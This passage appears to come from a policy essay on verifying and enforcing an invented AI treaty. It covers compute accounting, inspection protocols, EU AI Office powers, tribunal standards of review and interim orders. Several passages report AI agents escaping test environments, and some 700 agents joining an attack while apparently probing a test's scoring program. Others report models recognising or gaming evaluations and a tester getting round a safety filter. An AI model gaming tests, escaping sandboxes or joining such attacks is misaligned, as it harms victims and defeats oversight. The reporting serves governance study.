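"Compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart describe, can protect secrets without new devices. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip hours are too few for a violation. The work done in those hours can stay secret because inspectors don't need to examine it.

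Over 90 days, D's 50,000 chips had

50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours

Under the redrafted treaty, B owed a notice once D's own estimate reached about 0.77 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the tribunal assumes that D's chips never exceeded 50 per cent utilisation in training. Each chip then performs at most 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, and a run of that size needs

0.77 × 10^26 ÷ (1.8 × 10^18) ≈ 43 million chip-hours

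If inspectors can confirm that 65 million chip-hours went to something other than training, the other 43 million are too few for a large training run. D could therefore keep about 40 per cent of its site's work completely secret, and could choose which work that was. If D may have trained in 8-bit format at twice the speed, the allowance shrinks to about 21 million chip-hours, so the inspectors would have to establish the format first.

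They also don't have to check all 65 million hours. If a share *f* of the entries in D's register is false, and inspectors test *n* entries at random, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose D had labelled 30 million hours of training as customer service, which is 46 per cent of the 65 million. Ten random entries would include at least one false entry 99.8 per cent of the time. Even if each test detected a false entry only half the time, ten tests would detect at least one in 93 per cent of cases. If only 2 per cent of the entries were false, ten tests would usually find nothing, but that few false entries could change the result only if D's total was already close to the limit.

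The hard part is testing whether a log entry is accurate. For training, inspectors can start from a saved version of D's model, repeat the logged steps and compare the result with the next saved version. Repeating one thousandth of a training run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 chips about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the entry says the chips were answering customers' requests, inspectors would need the original requests, which D may have deleted to protect its customers, and the same request does not always produce an identical answer. Inspectors might then have to rely on billing records, network traffic and the power company's meter.

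A determined cheat could also do the training at a second site that A has never noticed, which these calculations don't cover. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings.

### A regulator that can demand answers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand much of what A can only request. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. For an evaluation, it can ask for access to the model through an API or for source code, and it can appoint independent experts.

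It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). D, with its invented revenue of $10 billion, could be fined up to $300 million. D might pay that to protect a model worth far more, but it would probably not accept having the model kept off the European market.

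The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model. The Commission had met Anthropic, another American developer, four or five times about its Mythos model without receiving such an offer, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be the day the Commission publicly confirmed them. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about their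 training data and copyright.

The companies may not have had to answer. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Mondaq, a related part of the law allows a company to ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. All of the companies replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that her staff still lacked an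 overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. No fine or compulsory evaluation appears to have become public by early December.

The law may also have a gap where A most needs access. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. A provider could therefore argue that its duties do not yet cover a model that escapes during an internal test. Virkkunen evidently reads the law more broadly, since she insists that companies must report such incidents, but no court has settled the question.

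Documents alone may not be enough either. Martino Lena argues that a developer's safety claim rests on choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that the law does not make developers disclose these as choices. An inspector at D should therefore ask for the test scores, and also who decided that the tests were sufficient and on what grounds.

A could copy the Commission's method without B's consent if D earns enough in A to fear losing that market. But a regulator has to protect the trade secrets it receives, so a tribunal may not be able to get evidence that D gives to a regulator in A or a third country unless the law allows the regulator to share it.

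### Investigators whom the company let in

Without a legal power to inspect, outsiders depend on the company's consent, but that can be enough to produce a published investigation, as it was after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Two outside organisations then examined it: METR, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave. All three published reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI reached its conclusion.

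METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents had mainly tried to find out how the test's scoring program worked. To reach that view, it almost certainly needed records of what the agents wrote and how they reasoned, which are among the most sensitive files a developer has. So a company can let outsiders study such material within weeks without publishing its weights or methods.

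An inspection can still produce unfavourable findings about a company that consented to it. Huxiu reports that safety experts who investigated the incident found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication among agents as early as May and let training continue.

A tribunal would still have reservations about such a report. METR described its own investigation as brief. The tribunal would have to ask who selected the records, whether the investigators could search on their own and whether the company could object to passages before publication. An investigator who works from a company's logs will also miss whatever the company failed to log, which is a real danger if Virkkunen is right that developers know little about what their agents do.

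OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate, because the attack was already public and had a known victim. D has admitted nothing, and B has told A that there is no breach. If D consented and an investigation took the same 37 days from the tribunal's order on 15 July, the report would arrive on 21 August, eleven days before the release.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting evaluators from outside organisations work inside it, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month. The White House Accord followed two and a half weeks after Amodei's commitment and included a promise of an external auditor or evaluator. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed a public version, in which safety teams from the EU would be placed inside the leading developers.

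Unlike every inspector in this dispute, an embedded evaluator is already there when the training starts, so she could have seen D's schedule in March. But she might not be able to tell A. Her contract may forbid it, the company may be able to end her access, and after a year among the engineers she may find it hard to accuse them. For her evidence to count before a tribunal, the treaty would have to let her answer the tribunal's questions, protect her from dismissal for doing so, and make the developer report any area she may not enter. Such evaluators could also alert B's regulator long before a foreign state has to complain.

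### An inspection protocol for D

The following invented protocol would give the tribunal a safe inspection of the kind that B's treaty obliges it to accept.

1. The inspectors answer two questions: whether the training compute behind D's new model was below 0.77 × 10^26 operations, above it, or impossible to place, and whether any run started from an earlier model.
2. There are five inspectors, none from A or B. Each state names one and the tribunal names three. They may not have worked for an AI developer in the previous year, and may not join one for two years afterwards. The parties compensate them for the wait.
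3. B may close part of the site. The inspectors count the chips there but do not examine their work, and they calculate as if every closed chip had trained D's model at 50 per cent utilisation.
4. The inspectors choose entries from D's register at random and compare them with the fingerprints in the joint registry and with the power company's records.
5. They pick 1,000 of D's chips at random, disconnect them from everything else and re-run samples of the logged training. D erases the memory under their supervision when they leave.
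6. D keeps the content of customers' requests encrypted. The inspectors see only times, volumes and whether a repeated request gives a matching result.
7. Only handwritten notes and the report leave the site. B has 24 hours to mark secrets in the report but may not change a finding.
8. Up to five approved advisers of A may read the full report in a locked room at B's embassy in A, and may send the inspectors questions through the tribunal.

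Paragraph 3 lets B keep military work secret, but chips closed to inspection raise the highest total that D could have reached. Everyone can calculate that effect, and nobody has to guess why access was refused. Paragraph 5 deals with the weakness in the JAMS rules. D could not prepare one convincing machine for the visitors, and rigging all 50,000 chips would be much harder, though perhaps not impossible for a state.

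If B objected on 18 July to producing the logs and the tribunal ordered the inspection three days later, the team could arrive on 24 July. The team would spend three days counting chips and sampling the register, seven re-running training and four writing its report, which it would deliver on 6 August, 26 days before the planned release. This assumes D stored its intermediate versions of the model. If D had deleted them, the inspectors could not repeat the training, and B would have broken its duty to keep records.

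On the second question, the inspectors could repeat the opening steps of D's later run. A model trained from scratch starts with random numbers as its weights, whereas one that continues an earlier model starts with that model's weights. Comparing the two files inside the sealed area would usually reveal a link, and the inspectors would need to report only "yes" or "no".

The first question might not get such a clear answer. Suppose B closes a hall to the inspectors because its army uses the 10,000 chips inside. Those chips had 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days, so they could have added at most 0.39 × 10^26 operations. The inspectors find 35 million chip-hours of training at 33 per cent utilisation in the rest of the site, which is 0.42 × 10^26 operations. The total is therefore between 0.42 and 0.81 × 10^26, and the limit falls within that range.

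As under the chemical convention, B would then have to offer something else. It could admit a single inspector to the hall, or prove that the chips there had no fast connection to the others. If it did neither, the arbitrators would have to decide whether 50 per cent was a fair assumption for chips nobody had examined, and how far to trust the inspectors' judgement on this.

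## How tribunals judge technical and scientific questions

The closed hall at D's site shows how one technical assumption can decide a case. B owed a notice only if the chips in the hall trained D's model at more than roughly 45 per cent utilisation. The total would exceed the limit at the assumed 50 per cent, but not at the 33 per cent that the inspectors found in the rest of the site. A has no way of learning the true figure.

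The tribunal could choose a figure itself, accept the one B prefers, or ask whether the inspectors had good reasons for theirs. Lawyers call this choice the standard of review, meaning how closely a tribunal re-examines someone else's technical judgement.

| Approach | What the tribunal asks | Argument for it | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide afresh | Is the judgement correct? | Bad science cannot protect the respondent | Lawyers end up doing the engineering |
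| Defer | Did the responsible state make the judgement in good faith? | The state has the staff and the data | The respondent judges its own case |
| Review the reasoning | Is the judgement coherent, and does respectable evidence support it? | Judges can examine reasoning without being scientists | A well-written file can hide poor work |

The choice arises only for judgements. The tribunal finds ordinary facts for itself from the evidence, such as how many chips the hall contains or whether a test took place.

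### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Community, the predecessor of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, whose farmers use these hormones, complained to the WTO. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets members set their own level of protection, but requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment.

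The Appellate Body ruled against the ban in January 1998. It told panels to assess the facts objectively, without deciding the science afresh or deferring totally to Europe. Europe had submitted studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer. According to a later WTO report in the same dispute, these studies had been found relevant but too general, because they did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle.

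Europe kept the ban, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory duties. After new opinions from its scientific committee, Europe banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and five others provisionally, and argued that the duties should end. A second panel sent written questions to individual scientists and international organisations. The United States argued in USTR's *U.S. Comments on the Experts' Responses* (2006) that the scientists agreed on several key propositions, though their answers were not identical. The panel sided with the United States and Canada.

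In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings on the science. The panel had in effect decided which scientists were right, whereas it should have reviewed Europe's assessment in four steps:

1. identify the scientific basis of the measure, which may be a minority view;
2. check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as reputable science;
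3. check that the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion is objective and coherent;
4. check that the conclusion gives enough support to the measure.

The 2008 WTO report also requires a risk assessment to show that the specific product could cause the harm. The assessment does not have to express the risk as a number, prove that the harm will happen or separate the product's contribution from that of other causes, but it cannot rest only on the theoretical uncertainty that always remains in science. The panel had not adequately addressed the risk that farmers would misuse the hormones, for example by giving higher doses.

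These rules would fit an AI model well. An essay on the dangers of AI would not count as an assessment of D's model, but D would not have to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. D would have to consider users who try to remove the safeguards as well as those who follow the instructions.

The test is less precise than its four numbered steps suggest. Peck, whose analysis the US National Agricultural Law Center publishes, thinks it gives governments more freedom to differ from international assessments while still requiring rigorous science. *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008) compares it to what the American judge Felix Frankfurter called a "mood" for reviewing officials' findings, rather than a set of rigid rules. Two panels could therefore apply the same test to the same evidence and reach different conclusions. The four steps do not specify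 where respect for national decisions should end, which Du (2010) treats as the crucial issue in *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after EC-Hormones II*.

The Appellate Body could not complete the analysis, so it never ruled on whether the new ban was lawful. In 2009 Europe and the United States instead agreed on a larger import quota for hormone-free beef.

### Mexico's corn decree

The United States won a clear ruling under the same body of law in December 2024. Mexico had issued a decree in February 2023 banning genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas and ordering government agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The USMCA panel had to decide whether Mexico had based these measures on relevant scientific principles and on either an international standard or a risk assessment suited to the circumstances.

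Mexico relied on a dossier of published studies. It argued that Mexicans eat far more corn than most people, often with little processing, so assessments made elsewhere might understate their risk. The argument is reasonable, but it required an assessment of that risk in Mexico. The panel found that Mexico had not made one, and the dossier was not a substitute. The United States won all seven of its claims, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

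The panel did not need to decide whether the corn was safe to eat. If D had no assessment of the model it was about to release, A could win in the same way, without asking the arbitrators to decide how dangerous the model was.

In the hormones and corn cases, the respondent had been cautious and the complainant wanted to sell it a product, so deference protected a government's right to be careful with its own people's health. But under the third promise in the invented treaty, A complains that B has been too lax, and deference would protect B's right to take a risk that people in A share. A tribunal should therefore defer less to B than the Appellate Body deferred to Europe. *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* gives this some support by arguing that trade judges should adjust the standard of review to the nature of the risk.

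### Research whaling in the Antarctic

The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government allow its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on conditions that it "thinks fit". Japan relied on this clause to continue whaling after the moratorium on commercial catches. From 2005, under its second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, Japan set yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia brought a case in 2010, arguing that the programme was not scientific research.

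In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), two scientists testified for Australia and one for Japan before the International Court of Justice, and the other side could cross-examine each of them. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, the judges rejected a four-part definition of scientific research that Australia had taken mainly from one of its experts, because they thought it described well-planned research, not what the whaling convention meant by the term. They also refused to decide whether Japan's research goals were important or whether its design was the best available.

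The court instead asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its own stated objectives. It found that JARPA II could broadly be called research, but it failed on reasonableness, largely because of gaps in Japan's own documents:

- Japan had roughly doubled the minke target from the previous programme, though the two programmes had much the same objectives.
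- The catch fell from 853 minke whales in the first season to 103 in 2012–13. In seven seasons the whalers took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, but Japan never revised its objectives or targets.
- The court found no study by Japan of whether it could kill fewer whales and use other methods more.
- Experts for both sides agreed that the way Japan had set the minke target lacked transparency.
- Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them related to the programme's objectives, after killing about 3,600 minke whales.

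The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Judge Yusuf (2014), dissenting in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, thought the court should have interpreted the convention and its guidelines without adding an "extraneous and undefined standard of review". Cannizzaro (2016), in *Proportionality and Margin of Appreciation in the Whaling Case*, sees two standards in the judgment, a looser one for whether the programme was research and a stricter one for whether its methods fitted its aims. Yusuf's complaint is fair, since Japan could hardly have known the test when it designed the programme. A and B can avoid this problem by writing the test into their treaty.

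The method would be useful to A because it holds a respondent to its own plan. But a developer could set very modest aims and meet all of them. A tribunal judging D would also have to ask whether the aims covered the serious risks, and the rules from the hormones case would help it answer that.

### Two pulp mills and no independent expert

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. *ICC-Commissioned Independent Experts and Environmental Disputes* (2011) recounts that the Spanish company ENCE stopped building one in October 2006. A Finnish company opened the other in 2007. A 1975 treaty required each state to inform the other about such projects and to prevent pollution. Argentina accused Uruguay of breaking both duties.

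The parties filed thousands of pages of data, and their experts drew opposite conclusions from them. Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, and Uruguay pointed to other sources of phosphorus along the river. Several scientists addressed the International Court of Justice as members of their state's legal team, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The judges said the scientists would have been more useful as expert witnesses, and then compared the data themselves.

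According to the International Court of Justice's *Causa relativa a las plantas de celulosa en el río Uruguay*, the court found in April 2010, by 13 votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. But it held by 11 votes to three that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duties on pollution. The mill's phosphorus was insignificant compared with that from other sources, and the evidence did not establish that the mill had caused the algae. The mill stayed open, and the finding of a procedural breach was Argentina's only remedy. Vinuesa (2010), in *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, agreed that there was a procedural breach but disagreed with the court's reasons for treating that finding as sufficient reparation.

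In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (2010), Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma called the court's treatment of the science methodologically flawed. They wrote that the court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. They also criticised judges for privately consulting *experts fantômes*, or phantom experts, because the parties cannot respond to the advice. They wrote that they were in no position to assess the evidence, and they did not claim that the mill had polluted the river. Their admission is more worrying than such a claim would have been, because it suggests that their colleagues may not have been able to assess the evidence either.

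*Declaration of Judge Yusuf* also argues that the court should have ordered an enquiry or an expert report, partly because the parties would have had more confidence in the result. The court has since used this power more often. In 2020 it appointed four experts to help calculate the war reparations Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it relied partly on their report when it awarded $325 million in 2022.

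### Who could advise a tribunal on AI

Scientific cases offer four main ways to bring in expertise, and each has a particular weakness in a field with few independent specialists.

| Source of expertise | Advantage | Known weakness | Added danger in an AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party experts | Each side can question the other's | They argue for the state that pays them | B can call D's engineers, while A's experts may never have used the model |
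| Tribunal-appointed experts | Both sides can comment on a neutral report | The tribunal may adopt their opinion without testing it | The expert may have designed the test D passed, or may hope to work for D |
| Technical members | They can follow the evidence directly | Their private advice may decide the case unseen | They may have worked for D or a competitor |
| Standing scientific body | It had methods and a reputation before the dispute | It may be slow, or avoid questions that divide its members | It may lack access to the model, or have cleared it already |

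The hormones litigation shows that an expert can have a conflict of interest without a financial stake. Two of the scientists the second panel consulted had helped prepare the international assessments that Europe's new opinions contradicted. The Appellate Body held that consulting them violated Europe's right to a fair process, because the panel had asked them to judge criticism of their own work. An AI evaluator who had written part of D's test would have the same conflict.

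Such conflicts will be hard to avoid. Outside evaluators usually need a developer's consent, and the developer can choose a friendlier evaluator next time. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Government institutes have their own funding, but A would be unlikely to accept the judgement of B's institute. Many of the most experienced people work for developers or recently did.

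It would be better to exclude only experts who have had ties to D or its direct competitors in the past two years, and to require the others to disclose any ties to developers. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would leave mostly people who have never tested an advanced model. A and B could pay experts from a common fund and guarantee them access, so that D could not punish them for an unfavourable report. For some questions, the tribunal could also use experts from other fields. A computer security specialist can judge who was able to copy D's weights, and a nuclear engineer can recognise a weak safety argument.

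The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research and do not test models, so the panel could tell a tribunal what researchers generally believe, but not what D's model can do.

A and B chose two technical members instead of a separate expert like the one on the Indus dams. Their arbitration clause should also require these members to raise any decisive point of their own with both parties before the award. Otherwise the members could, like *experts fantômes*, influence the award with views the parties had no chance to answer, and they would also have a vote.

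### Judging D's safeguards

Suppose A complains under the third promise and D has departed from the measures listed in Annex 2. D must then show that its own measures protect at least as well. It submits a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written such cases for regulators.

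A developer might claim in a safety case that its AI model cannot help a user break into a power grid. It could argue that the model failed tests of that ability, or that filters would stop a dangerous answer even if the model could produce one. A tribunal could ask four questions about this safety case. The findings in the table are invented.

| Question | Where the tribunal would look | Finding about D |
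|---|---|---|
| Did D assess the risk? | The assessment, and the version of the model it covers | It covers the model of 10 May, but D trained the model further in June |
| Did D follow its own method? | The test plan and the logs | D planned 600 hours of attempts to defeat the safeguards and did 90 |
| Did D answer contrary evidence? | Messages and test reports | One tester got round a filter in April, and the file does not mention it |
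| Did anyone outside D review it? | The reviewer's contract and report | The reviewer saw a summary but could not use the model |

D did 15 per cent of the testing it had planned, a gap similar to the one between Japan's minke target and its last recorded catch. D might answer that its testers stopped because they had found nothing new for two weeks. That could be a good reason, and the tribunal could check whether anyone had written it down at the time. If nobody had, the tribunal should suspect that D invented the explanation for the hearing.

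These four findings would justify a ruling that D has not shown that its safeguards match Annex 2, but they would not prove that the model is dangerous. The model could be safe even if D prepared its file carelessly. However, the treaty places the burden of proof on D in this situation, and D can correct the file by finishing the tests.

The opposite error, checking only that a safety case exists and that a reviewer has signed it, is worse. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open in the aircraft's safety case. An official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that an outside adviser had approved their work without examining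 it properly. A tribunal that made only those two checks would have approved the safety case too.

The tribunal also has to decide whose judgement it is reviewing. If B's regulator employed its own testers, questioned D and gave reasons, its view deserves some weight. If the regulator only forwarded D's file, it made no judgement of its own, and the tribunal should examine the company's claims as it would any other interested party's.

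### Why a tribunal could hardly certify a model as safe

A ruling that D was careful would not mean that its model is harmless. Evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is harmless either, as Britain's AI Security Institute has said. According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, testing before release has become harder to rely on because more models recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it concluded that the model had not reached the company's next thresholds for dangerous abilities, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out such abilities with confidence.

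Some of the difficulty is statistical. If a model fails dangerously with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 clean tests, D could therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If users make a million similar requests a day, those results would still be consistent with up to 1,000 dangerous failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, D would need about three million clean tests. The calculation assumes that real users behave like the testers and that the model behaves the same way with both. The safety report casts doubt on these assumptions.

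Many lawyers would reply that courts regularly deal with this kind of uncertainty. Judges who are neither doctors nor engineers decide whether a drug caused an illness or a bridge was badly designed, even when the experts disagree. They do not need certainty, because the burden of proof determines who loses when doubt remains. In 2018 the International Court of Justice awarded Costa Rica $120,000 for the lost benefits of a damaged wetland, although the two states in the case had used different methods to value the damage and reached very different sums.

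Courts can find that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. So D could not defend weak safeguards just by showing that its competitors' safeguards were equally weak.

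This reply is convincing for the third promise. The tribunal would have to decide whether D's safeguards were appropriate given what D knew or could have found out, which is close to what courts decide in negligence cases. If it refused to decide, B would be free to ignore the promise. But the radios were an obvious remedy for a familiar danger, and judges in drug cases can usually consult trials or records of many patients. For the gravest AI risks, experts have no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate how well a safeguard works. The tribunal could order D to complete its tests or fix the filter its tester had defeated, but it would have little basis for predicting how the model will behave once millions of people use it. If the tribunal rejects A's claim, it should say only that D's safeguards met the treaty's standard on the evidence before it, because D could otherwise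 advertise the award as proof that its model is safe.

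## Getting a ruling in time and having it obeyed

Even under A and B's own arbitration clause, the award would arrive on 11 October, 40 days after D plans to release its model. No existing tribunal has decided a comparable dispute that quickly.

### How long rulings take

Epoch AI ranks models on a capabilities index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes rest on differences smaller than the margin of error, so the lead probably changed less often than this. The trend in the top score is less sensitive to this problem. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about eight points.

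WTO disputes run on a different timescale. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, measured how long each stage took in about 600 disputes between 1995 and mid-2020.

| Stage | Limit or guideline | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations, until members set up a panel | 2 months | 5.4 months |
| Panel | 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 2 to 3 months | 4.3 months |
| Time to comply, if an arbitrator sets it | 15 months | 11.5 months |
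| Compliance panel | 3 months | 13.2 months |

Under WTO rules, a panel should "in no case" take more than nine months (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Timing of Panel Reports*, 2018), but the average is almost twice that. The WTO's *Resolving disputes* (2015) nevertheless calls the system "one of the fastest in the world", which is fair compared with other tribunals between states. The International Court of Justice took three years and ten months to decide the whaling case and almost 14 years to decide Bosnia's case against Serbia.

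The next table assumes that A complains on 1 June of year 1 and that the lead keeps changing every seven weeks.

| Route | Time to the first ruling | Date | Changes of lead by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B's own clause | 132 days | 11 October, year 1 | About 3 |
| WTO panel, average | 22.5 months | April, year 3 | About 14 |
| Law of the sea arbitration, median | 45 months | March, year 5 | About 28 |
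| International Court of Justice, as in the whaling case | 46 months | April, year 5 | About 29 |

If B appealed the WTO ruling and then disputed whether it had complied, the averages add up to 51.5 months, which would take the case into September of year 5.

By the time the panel reported in year 3, the highest score on Epoch AI's index would have risen by about 26 points, or three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with openly published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If D's model were at the frontier on 1 September, anyone could probably download a similarly capable model by the new year, long before the report. A late ruling would therefore do little about D's current model, but it could still settle whether two linked training runs count as one, which would matter for D's next model.

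### Orders while the case is pending

A tribunal can protect A before the final ruling by ordering provisional measures. The International Court of Justice has done this within a day. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them they could contact their consulate. Germany went to the court on 2 March 1999, after Karl's execution, and the next day the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay Walter's. Arizona executed him that day. In June 2001 the court held that its provisional orders are binding, since their purpose is to protect rights that the final judgment may confirm.

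Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a traditional test with five parts and criticises the court for lately picking and choosing among them. Applied to A's request, they would be roughly these:

1. The tribunal appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction. The arbitration clause should be enough.
2. The right that A claims is plausible. A has a treaty promise that D will test its model before release.
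3. The order would protect that right. A delay would leave time for the tests.
4. Without the order, the right could suffer harm that no later ruling can repair.
5. The harm could occur before the final ruling. D's release date comes before the award.

The fourth condition depends on how D releases the model. If customers use it on D's own servers, D can switch it off later, though some harm would remain because users may already have misused it and competitors may have trained their own models on its answers. But if D publishes the weights, thousands of people can copy them within hours. D cannot find or delete those copies, and their owners can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An order to take down the original file would change almost nothing, so a tribunal should treat the harm from publishing weights as irreparable.

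The tribunal would also have to choose what to order.

| Order | Cost if A's claim later fails | How A could check that B obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Almost none | Compare them with the fingerprints in the joint registry |
| Admit inspectors | Disruption, and some risk to secrets | The inspectors report whether they got in |
| Delay the release | Lost sales, and perhaps D's lead | A public release is easy to see, but secret use by B's army is not |
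| Stop a training run | Idle chips, though D can resume from a saved version | Power meters and inspectors |

An order to preserve logs should need the least evidence. An order to delay the release for 40 days should need more, because that is most of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead. D's disputed run ended in May, so an order to stop training would help only if D had begun another run.

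Such orders come quickly but decide little. The International Court of Justice took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine in 2022, and 28 days to order Israel to prevent genocide in Gaza in 2024. *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* (Alexianu, 2024) points out that the second order did not find that Israel had broken international law, only that South Africa's claim was plausible. The court may also find later that it had no jurisdiction, as it did for Ukraine's claims about the use of force. *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* (Völkerrechtsblog) argues that the order to suspend operations has therefore probably lapsed.

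According to research cited in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025), compliance with the International Court of Justice's provisional measures is around 50 per cent and falling. The paper also says that Russia, Israel and Myanmar have largely ignored the orders against them. Under rules in force since February 2026, the court will normally publish the reports it requests from states on their compliance (*The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports*, Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). Publication will not force states to obey, but it makes a false report riskier because outsiders can check it.

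### Acting before the tribunal exists

Another problem for A is that the arbitrators would not all be in place until 13 July. The law of the sea convention lets its standing tribunal in Hamburg issue orders in the meantime, as it did in the *Arctic Sunrise* case. Commercial arbitration uses an emergency arbitrator, who decides one urgent request and then leaves the case to others. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, the emergency arbitrator has 15 days from receiving the file to decide. Since 2021, however, those rules have not allowed emergency arbitrators in cases based on a treaty, so A and B would need to write their own emergency rules.

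Expedited panels shorten the main case instead. WTO panels aim to finish within three months in urgent cases, but they cannot order a respondent to wait while they work. A could adopt the urgent timetable from the EU–Australia agreement, but it would end on 24 September, which is also too late.

A standstill duty needs no order at all. Competition law often forbids two companies to merge until a regulator has reviewed the plan, and an AI treaty could similarly forbid a release while a complaint is pending. The obvious danger is that A would file complaints to hold back a competitor of its own developers. These invented terms try to limit that:

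1. From the day a party gives notice of arbitration about a model, the other party shall ensure that the developer keeps all records and does not publish the model's weights.
2. An emergency judge, whom the parties have appointed in advance, decides within 10 days whether the complaint is plausible. If it is not, the standstill ends.
3. The emergency judge may also delay other forms of release, admit inspectors or pause a training run. The tribunal reviews these orders within 14 days of its formation.
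4. The standstill and all such orders end with the award, or after 150 days if that is earlier.
5. The complainant deposits $50 million, which goes to the developer if the tribunal finds the complaint abusive.

A would give notice on 16 June and have a decision by 26 June, 67 days before D's planned release. The 150 days would run until 13 November, which leaves room for the tribunal's one permitted extension. If B let D publish the weights anyway, B would have broken a clear rule and the tribunal would not need to decide how dangerous the model was, but A would still have lost what the rule was meant to protect.

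### What the final award could order

The law of state responsibility offers several remedies, which fit a secret training run with varying success.

- **Declaration.** The tribunal finds that B broke the treaty. This was all Argentina obtained for Uruguay's procedural breaches over the pulp mills.
- **Cessation.** B must end a continuing breach. It could still send the missing notice and have the model tested, but it cannot stop a run that finished in May.
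- **Guarantees of non-repetition.** B undertakes to prevent another breach, for instance by passing a law. In LaGrand the court accepted an American programme to inform officials about consular rights as meeting Germany's request for a general assurance.
- **Restitution.** B must restore the earlier situation, which could mean making D delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Between rival states, nobody could prove that the last copy was gone.
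- **Compensation.** B pays for damage that somebody can value. A missing notice may have caused none.

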